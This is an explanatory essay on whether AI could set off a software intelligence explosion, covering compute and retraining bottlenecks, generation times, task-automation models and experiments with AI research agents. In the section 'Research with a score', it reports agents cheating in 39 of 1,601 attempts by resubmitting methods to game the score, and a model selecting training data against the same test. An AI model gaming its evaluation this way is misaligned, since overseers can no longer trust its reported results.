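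Forethought's last argument is that developers can improve AI in several ways, including small experiments, better data and better software around a finished model. A shortage of chips would have to block all of them to stop progress. Forethought also finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than thirtyfold. This is mostly a judgement about what very able researchers could do, and it leads Forethought to expect σ to be between 0.83 and 1.

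In that range, the shortage of experiments would matter little at first but could matter a great deal later. Forethought puts the chance of a large explosion despite the shortage at 10% to 40%. It defines a large explosion as one in which better software increases effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware. Effective training compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

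### Three months for every new model

Better training algorithms produce a better AI researcher only once somebody trains a new model with them. In early 2025, leading developers' training runs took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether the need to retrain would stop the loop of AI systems improving AI.

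Forethought starts with a median case in which software has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. It then splits each round of progress into two steps, finding better algorithms and training a new model with them. Both steps have to take half as long for the pace to double. Five software doublings halve the research time. A sixth can halve the training time, because a developer can use more efficient algorithms to train an equally capable model faster, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but about 20% more gradually.

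Retraining slows a fast explosion more than a slow one. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. In the 17-month path to a tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculated, software has to double about 2.6 times for each doubling of the pace. Adding one more doubling for retraining, as Forethought does, would lengthen the 17 months to about 23.

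This reasoning assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software quality becomes infinite in the simulation.

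| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take at least three times as long with 100-day runs, and two to two and a half times as long with 30-day runs. Part of the slowdown arises because the simulated company spends half its computing power on retraining, leaving only half for research. Forethought concludes that an explosion would probably take at least ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter.

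A developer can avoid some of the delay of retraining from scratch by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, or by finding ways to run it with less compute. Research can also continue during a training run. Forethought thinks these improvements to existing models might allow a very fast intelligence explosion, but its simulation of retraining leaves them out.

It is unclear how far AI systems could improve without a new pre-training run. Ord considers an AI agent that keeps redesigning the surrounding software that manages its tools and instructions. Each redesign might take only seconds, but he thinks the gains would soon run out if the model itself never changed. Further training does change the model, but it takes longer, and the next model may still need a new pre-training run.

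### Why the length of a generation matters

The simulation reaches infinity only because training can keep getting faster without limit. If training speed has a limit, Ord says the outcome depends on generation time, the time from one AI system to the next.

Each round of AI improvement takes time, but the usual equations for an intelligence explosion assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. Ord compares this feedback loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short for us to notice, so an equation without steps describes them well, but it would describe steps of several months less well.

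Suppose each generation takes three months and adds *A*<sup>2</sup> to the system's ability, *A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after fifteen months it is above three million. But *A* never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. With the continuous equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup>, where *t* counts generations, *A* would reach infinity at the end of the first three months.

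Mathematicians call a date at which a curve shoots up to infinity a vertical asymptote. The models of software progress described earlier have one whenever *r* is above 1, so it is easy to assume that any growth faster than exponential must lead to one. Ord gives a counterexample:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

Here the growth rate is log *A*, which rises as *A* rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Squaring *A* doubles log *A* and therefore the growth rate. The next squaring requires twice as large an increase in log *A*, but log *A* is now rising twice as fast, so every squaring takes equally long. If it takes a year, *A* goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third. Growth keeps accelerating, but *A* is finite on every date.

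To tell the two kinds of growth apart, we can add up the time that *A* needs to climb to infinity. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), each small step d*A* takes d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the total time is:

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*)

The integral runs from the starting level of *A* to infinity. If *A* starts at 1, the integral is 1 when *f*(*A*) is *A*<sup>2</sup> and 10 when it is *A*<sup>1.1</sup>. When *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the integral is infinite for any starting level above 1, so *A* never reaches infinity.

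Growth like *A* log *A* could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and learning from each other made each one slightly more productive as their number rose. Ord admits that any duplication of work or increase in difficulty could easily upset this balance. This kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, is a narrow exception in continuous equations, but it is the only kind of faster-than-exponential growth possible when the generation time is fixed.

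An intelligence explosion can reach infinity in a limited time only if its generations get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. They do in the speed explosion that Chalmers described, where each generation takes half as long as the one before. If the nth generation instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the generations still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

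Ord proves that there is a vertical asymptote exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and ability grows without limit over the generations. In the halving example, adding 1 to *A* each generation would be enough. The generation times in the other example shrink too slowly to have a finite total, so even multiplying *A* by a trillion each generation would not produce an asymptote.

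A falling doubling time isn't enough either, because it can fall while each training run still takes three months. If a new model is 64 times as good as the last, that is six doublings in three months, or about one every two weeks. The doubling time falls further if the next model improves by a larger factor.

### When generations stop getting shorter

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as redesigning the software around a model, take seconds. Pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. Each might become much faster, but probably not without limit.

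He therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. While AI is taking over the research, generations get shorter and progress accelerates. Once generations are as short as they can be, progress grows exponentially if each system improves on the last by the same factor. Later, progress slows as AI approaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or data.

The steady phase could still be very fast. If every generation doubled software quality, software would improve 16-fold a year with three-month generations and 4,096-fold with one-month generations. The shortest possible generation time therefore matters a great deal, even though nobody expects progress to become infinite.

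Ord's result doesn't refute the most worrying part of the argument. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster, a decade of advances would arrive every year, even if progress never accelerated again. This could happen with a fixed generation time if each new system improved enough on the last. A three-month training run therefore can't rule out a tenfold speed-up, although it makes one harder to achieve through a long series of small improvements that each need a new model.

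An explosion also becomes harder to recognise from early measurements. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10%, 20% and then 30% in three successive months, the standard equations would suggest a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. The same figures also fit growth that speeds up every month but always stays finite. An *r* above 1 over a limited range is therefore only weak evidence for an explosion, because it doesn't show how much shorter the generations can get. Ord suggests governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

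## Whether the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest

AI researchers might have to wait for people as well as for experiments and training runs. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here. If AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes only ten times faster. A cleverer AI or a million more copies wouldn't speed it up further, because AI's part already takes no time.

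Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as a person, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

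As long as people do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. An AI 100 times as fast as people already speeds it up 9.2 times. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% makes the limit ten times higher. Whether people hold back an explosion therefore depends mostly on how their share of the work changes. If it halves every year, the limit doubles every year and may never be what slows research down.

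### Automating half of a laboratory

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, applies this reasoning to all kinds of research. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Its progress depends on how many tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones sets σ to 0.5 in most of his examples, so task speeds combine as in Amdahl's law.

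People account for about two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest. If machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks and did them infinitely well, research would go four times as fast. To make research go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, even if it did them infinitely well.

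With 90% of the human tasks automated, the limit on the speedup rises to 225-fold. The tasks left to people used to take up a fifteenth of the work, so making everything else instant speeds research up 15-fold. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on those tasks, which makes them 15 times as fast, for a total speedup of 15 × 15 = 225. This assumes that 15 times as many people can do the remaining work 15 times as fast, which is doubtful if its steps have to happen in order.

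There is some evidence for a σ of 0.5. In 2019 Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median was close to 0.5. But they studied how results varied with the people on a team, so their study is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones similarly points out that computers can invert matrices, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

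These examples show that a machine that excels at one task helps research only a little, but not how much an AI that could do most tasks would help. Benjamin Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI takes over matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, but drug development much less, because mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking. AI research is somewhere in between, because it is mostly software but also needs experiments.

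New machines can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, who commented on the paper, points out that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the research. If the same happened in AI research, the human share could stay large even as AI learned one task after another.

### More tasks and more workers

Jones calculates how much faster research goes when AI can do a given share of the tasks, but in his model faster research doesn't increase that share. Tadepalli models AI research with this feedback included, so faster research increases the share of tasks AI can do. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Getting better at a task AI can already do therefore counts as an efficiency improvement, although most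 people would call it a capability improvement.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 9,000 digital workers. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the company can spread its people and AI workers evenly over the work and get the research effort of 10,000 people. If AI then learns more tasks, the company gains nothing, because it only spreads the same workers over more kinds of work. To do more research, it needs more efficient AI, so that the same chips can run more workers.

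Now suppose AI becomes unlimitedly efficient but can still do only 90% of the tasks. All 1,000 people work on the remaining 10%, and total research effort can't rise above:

*L*/(1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

*L* is the number of people and α is the share of tasks AI can do. If σ is 0, nothing can replace human work on the remaining tasks, and the limit is ten times the effort of the people alone, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's best guess, the limit is about 370 times. It is higher because AI might, for example, run a preliminary test of every idea before a person chooses among them. With a duplication exponent, λ, of 0.5, 370 times the effort would make research about 19 times as fast.

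An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When software quality rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The exponents λ and β are the same as in the standard model, and the efficiency returns equal *r* when η is 1. The capability returns measure how many times the limit set by human work doubles each time research effort doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

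In this model, an explosion doesn't require full automation. People always keep some tasks, but their share of tasks can shrink fast enough that it never stops the acceleration. Most other models begin when AI can already do everything, so they don't show whether an explosion might start earlier.

### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining four estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance. Together they imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff, barely more than an intelligence explosion requires.

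The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead, assuming that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He estimates how research hours are divided between short and long tasks from the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to extra computing power for training. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

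Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs:

| | Best guess | 95% interval | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The efficiency condition alone failed in 37% of simulations, the capability condition alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. Both conditions held in the remaining 49%, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Those ranges are rather pessimistic about capability, because the ranges for σ and for the effect of longer time horizons extend further below his best guesses than above them. As a result, the median capability returns in the simulations were only 2.01.

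The rate at which AI becomes more efficient is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten. Efficiency returns only about 6% below the best guess would rule out an explosion in the model.

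Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. If a fixed supply of experiments cut the efficiency returns to a third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for *r*, the returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.36. The model also makes two assumptions that could lead it to understate the chance of an explosion. It assumes that AI never learns to do the last of the human tasks, and it would count an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task.

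The capability estimate looks well above the threshold, but it assumes METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real research. METR chose them to test AI, and a test that takes a person weeks is expensive to build, so the set probably has too few long tasks. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over only 30% of the remaining work. The capability returns would still be about 1.4 if σ stayed at 0.61, but only about 0.5 if σ were also 0.

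### Two rejected papers

Tests of whole research projects show more directly what AI still can't do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how to understand and control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when an AI model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

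Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for GPUs. The agents could use the internet but couldn't look up the answers, because the findings weren't online. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

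The agents did almost all of the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' early ideas also resembled those the original authors had started with.

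The agents did much worse once those ideas began to fail. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not exist. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

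Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers caught many of the faults the authors later found. The reviewer built into the agents' software never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they should have started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half their model credits unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, although it used up its credits in just over two days.

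This is a good test of whether a researcher could hand AI an open-ended question and get back something useful. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, so they were hard to fool. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also had far more time and computing power than the agents did. Two questions are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed at research in general.

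Kapoor and Narayanan, who describe AI as a normal technology, are among the co-authors. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Bias could have affected the choice of questions and the interpretation of the failures, but it is unlikely to explain the rejections because the reviews were so negative. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and stronger models.

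### An AI paper that passed review

An AI-written paper has done better with reviewers who knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe their system, The AI Scientist, which thinks of ideas, checks whether they are new, runs experiments and writes papers. They submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference.

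One of the three papers got an average score of 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if Lu and colleagues hadn't arranged beforehand to withdraw it. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so two acceptances out of three would have been typical. Lu and colleagues judged none of the papers good enough for the main conference.

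People also picked out the most promising ideas and results at each stage, although they didn't change the papers. The experiment shows that AI can sometimes produce an acceptable paper from start to finish, but not how often. Passing review is also weak evidence of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. About half of the papers one committee accepted would have failed a second round.

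The AI Scientist used models from 2025 or earlier, and its papers improved as newer models came out. Lu and colleagues measured this improvement with an automated reviewer they built. It predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers did, so its scores are useful for spotting a trend but not reliable for judging a single paper.

### Research with a score

AI does much better when it can measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents research AI alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs.

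Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. A method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these problems had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

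The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The AI result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck makes it look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

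On all ten problems, the agents' top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which is more convincing. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea performed no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to AI improving its successor, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on a test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had chosen its training data by repeatedly checking it against the same test, so the gap between the two models may be larger in other situations.

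Because a computer does the scoring, researchers can repeat such experiments hundreds of times and compare the results objectively. But people had already chosen the problems and built the benchmarks, which may be the hardest part of the research. The agents also relied heavily on familiar methods. On the problem of agreeing with users, they used the same basic approach from earlier research in 98% of their attempts.

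Even with a score, the agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope that chance would raise its score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a more serious problem in research that is hard to check. The results could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI notice.

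### The work left to people

In these experiments, AI could do the engineering and search for better methods when it had a reliable score. People still had to choose good questions, decide what would count as an answer and recognise when an approach had failed. Nobody knows how much of AI research this work makes up. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. The companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their work that AI does, but a share of hours doesn't show which tasks the rest of the work depends on.

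AI can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many more ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents didn't need to know in advance which methods would work, because each test took only half an hour on one GPU. If a test takes days or a whole training run, the same number of chips can run fewer tests, so choosing the right ideas to test matters much more. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an AI has worked for several days.

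If every important result needs human approval, a larger AI workforce also creates more work that only people can do. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed more methods than any person could have checked by rerunning them all. AI reviewers might take over some of this work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers correctly kept rejecting the agents' drafts, but the experiment included no good papers, so we can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

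The results also cast doubt on Tadepalli's assumption that AI can do all tasks up to a certain length. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment managed days of engineering but failed at decisions that might take an experienced researcher an hour. Time horizons, which METR measures mostly on software tasks with clear goals, could keep doubling without AI getting much better at such decisions. The share of work left to people would then shrink more slowly than he estimates, and his estimate of 3.45 for capability returns would be too high.

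## Whether progress slows once AI matches humans

Even if AI eventually learns the judgement that the agents in these experiments lacked, and can do everything a human researcher does, the argument from copies must also assume that human ability isn't a natural stopping point for AI. AI can learn from what people have already done until it is as good as the best researchers, but after that nobody can show it how to do better.

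### A ceiling or a slowdown

A ceiling would mean that AI never becomes better than people at research, whatever methods developers use. With a slowdown, AI would still pass human level but then improve more slowly, perhaps because developers need a new source of training data, so superhuman researchers would arrive later.

The AI workforce could keep growing whether or not progress slows at human level, because a company can make a human-level AI researcher cheaper to run without making it more intelligent. Human researchers already find ways to do this, so AI researchers of equal ability should too.

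It is less clear that this growth would accelerate. Eth and Davidson estimate that the returns to research effort, *r*, are between 0.5 and 2 on a fixed number of chips, but this range relies on a guess that new capabilities double *r*. Without that doubling, *r* would be between 0.25 and 1, and the workforce would grow at a steady rate at best, and more probably at a falling one. A ceiling at human level could therefore prevent an explosion even if the number of copies kept rising.

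### Extendible methods and the human range

Chalmers argues from three premises that AI won't stop at human level. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster, ban or lack of interest gets in the way.

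His argument for the second premise has three steps:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. People will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to build more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so whether the argument succeeds depends on step 1.

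Some methods of creating intelligence aren't extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce smarter people. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron might also produce human-level intelligence, but beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation wouldn't be any smarter. Chalmers thinks machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If simulated brains came first, they could run on faster hardware and help find an extendible method.

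Chalmers thinks humans are unlikely to be close to the highest possible intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper limit so recently. Minds can also differ in so many ways that there is probably some route to higher intelligence. Even if every small change to a mind like ours made it worse, a designer could jump straight to a very different kind of mind. He also finds it implausible that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level.

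In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow. The difference between a dull person and a genius may be tiny compared with the range of possible minds, even though it seems enormous to us. He suggests that we are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we started one because we were the first to reach that level. On this view, an AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might cross the rest of it quickly.

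These arguments are better at showing that progress won't stop at human level than that it won't slow down there. Chalmers's definition requires that a method be easy to improve, but the two sides disagree about whether it still would be once AI reaches human level. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious reason intelligence might not keep building on itself. If the first generation were 10% more intelligent than its creators, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21% above where it began. He replies that a 10% gain would more likely lead to breakthroughs worth well over 10%, and that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

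AI experts seem to take a slowdown seriously. According to an 80,000 Hours essay, experts see a 40% to 60% chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct, but only a 10% chance that AI becomes vastly more capable than humans within two years of matching them. The essay describes the 10% estimate as too low.

### Running out of human examples

One reason to expect progress to slow near human level is that pre-training teaches a language model to predict text that people have written. A model that predicts perfectly what a physicist would write next must capture what the physicist knows, but the training doesn't reward it for writing anything better. It can still acquire more knowledge than any single person has, because it learns from experts in every field.

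The supply of text is also limited. Chan and colleagues, citing a 2024 forecast by Pablo Villalobos and others, warn that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers can respond by using text more efficiently or having models write some of it. A shortage of text would affect AI at any level of ability, so it is a reason to expect a slowdown at human level only if it arrives at about the same time as human-level AI.

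Developers also pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but these demonstrations do stop helping near human level. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a superhuman system. Developers can rely on grading for a while instead, because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who couldn't design a faster engine can still time a car's laps. But if a grader can't tell whether a long argument is right, the model may learn to write arguments that only look right.

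### Games and mathematics

Models can keep improving after they match humans by learning from attempts that pass an automatic check, because no person then has to know the solution. But the model has to succeed occasionally. If one attempt in a thousand works, 10,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If none works, it learns nothing, so developers need hard problems that it can sometimes solve.

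Go is the clearest example of AI continuing to improve after matching humans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from games between people. Its developer, DeepMind, then built AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. Chess programs have also become much stronger since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

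Human level was no barrier in these games. But a computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly, and the rules determine who won. Research has no such simulator, and people often disagree about which result is better.

Mathematics is a harder test, because the problems are open-ended but a computer can still check many of the answers. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. The best AI scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched this level in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain such a large difference.

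A benchmark can only show that AI solves problems whose answers people already know. Proofs of new results would be better evidence of superhuman ability. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

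A proof checked in Lean is convincing even if no mathematician could have found it, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. It is harder to judge a model's intelligence from the manuscripts, because a model that finds one new proof after thousands of agents have tried may be no cleverer than a good mathematician with thousands of assistants. This may not matter much for the argument from copies, as long as a computer can pick out the successful attempt.

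Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. So a model can score near the top of a research-level mathematics test and still be below human level in part of AI research.

### Fields without quick checks

Progress depends heavily on how long it takes to check an AI's work. An AI that gets feedback every minute can go through 1,440 rounds of trial and error in a day, but if each round needs a two-week experiment on living cells, it can only go through 26 in a year. A bigger laboratory can test more ideas in each round but can't make cells grow faster. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

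Chalmers considered a similar possibility, which he called a correlation obstacle. AI might be able to keep improving one ability by itself, such as programming, without its other abilities improving too. He thought programming ability might correlate with some kinds of reasoning, but perhaps not with the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Even then, AI that is better at programming might be better at building systems that have the missing ability, so a weak link between the two abilities might be enough for both to improve.

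A software intelligence explosion only requires AI to surpass people at AI research. If AI's progress in biology slowed at human level, new medicines would take longer to arrive, but AI could continue improving AI software. A slowdown would matter more in the parts of AI research where work can't be checked quickly, such as choosing a research question or judging whether a result will hold in a full-size model.

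Some of this judgement may be learnable too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations. The results of past experiments could serve as training data for such predictions. They would be less useful for judging ideas unlike anything people have tried, and a superhuman researcher would presumably have many such ideas.

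### What a more intelligent researcher adds

Nobody has data on researchers more capable than any human, so anyone who models an intelligence explosion has to extrapolate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) convert greater ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers.

Suppose that making researchers one standard deviation more productive makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as does tripling their number. Suppose also that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed by 1.5 again. In this model, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 5.7 standard deviations, which is equivalent to having about 500 times as many average researchers.

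The author accepts that perhaps no number of average researchers could do what one genius does, but replies that the calculation still works if each step up in ability keeps bringing the same gain. A slowdown would break that assumption, and data from within the human range can't test it.

It is uncertain how much each increase in compute would speed up research. The paper's main assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research about four times as fast. The author checked this using a survey of AI researchers and a separate estimate of the compute needed to reach each level of ability, and got 2.2 times. After four tenfold increases, research would be about 256 times as fast under the first estimate and about 23 times as fast under the second.

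One reader argued that the gains could become larger above human level, because the first AI to surpass everyone would find many undiscovered ideas that were easy for it but had been almost impossible for anyone before. The author found this plausible and suggested looking for signs of the same effect among the very best human researchers. If they benefit in this way, the gap between the best and the tenth best should be unusually large.

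The author also expects most of the progress in an explosion to come from AI becoming more intelligent, because there would already be so many copies that adding more would help less. If so, a slowdown at human level would prevent most of that progress.

### How far software can improve

Software progress has to end somewhere, and for a few problems mathematicians know the limit. For instance, sorting a long list by comparing its items takes a certain minimum number of comparisons, and common methods already come close to that minimum. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for the computing power needed to train an AI to do good research, so estimates start from the human brain.

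Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. In early 2025, Forethought expected training GPT-6 to take about 10<sup>29</sup>. If each of the model's calculations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. The paper then estimates how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

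| Step | Possible improvement in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learn as efficiently as a human brain | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold |
| Improve on the brain | 10<sup>4</sup>-fold to 10<sup>10</sup>-fold |
| Both together | 10<sup>9</sup>-fold to 10<sup>15</sup>-fold |

There are several reasons to think the brain is far from optimal. It learns from very little data for its size, and people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study. Brains also have to fit inside a body, and people have to coordinate through language. Evolution found the design by blind search, and people differ widely in ability despite having similar brains. Forethought's rough estimate is a trillionfold improvement, the middle of the combined range.

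The first step depends on guesses about both the brain and GPT-6. A brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second would do about 10<sup>24</sup> in 30 years. If the true rate were 100 times higher, the gap between GPT-6 and the brain would shrink from 100,000-fold to 1,000-fold.

The second step is weaker still. It comes from Davidson and Houlden, who listed ways to improve on the brain and guessed a low and a high value for each. For some items, they asked people with relevant expertise to guess. Multiplying the low guesses gives 10<sup>4</sup>, and multiplying the high ones gives 10<sup>12</sup>. They reduced the upper figure to 10<sup>10</sup> because it seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice.

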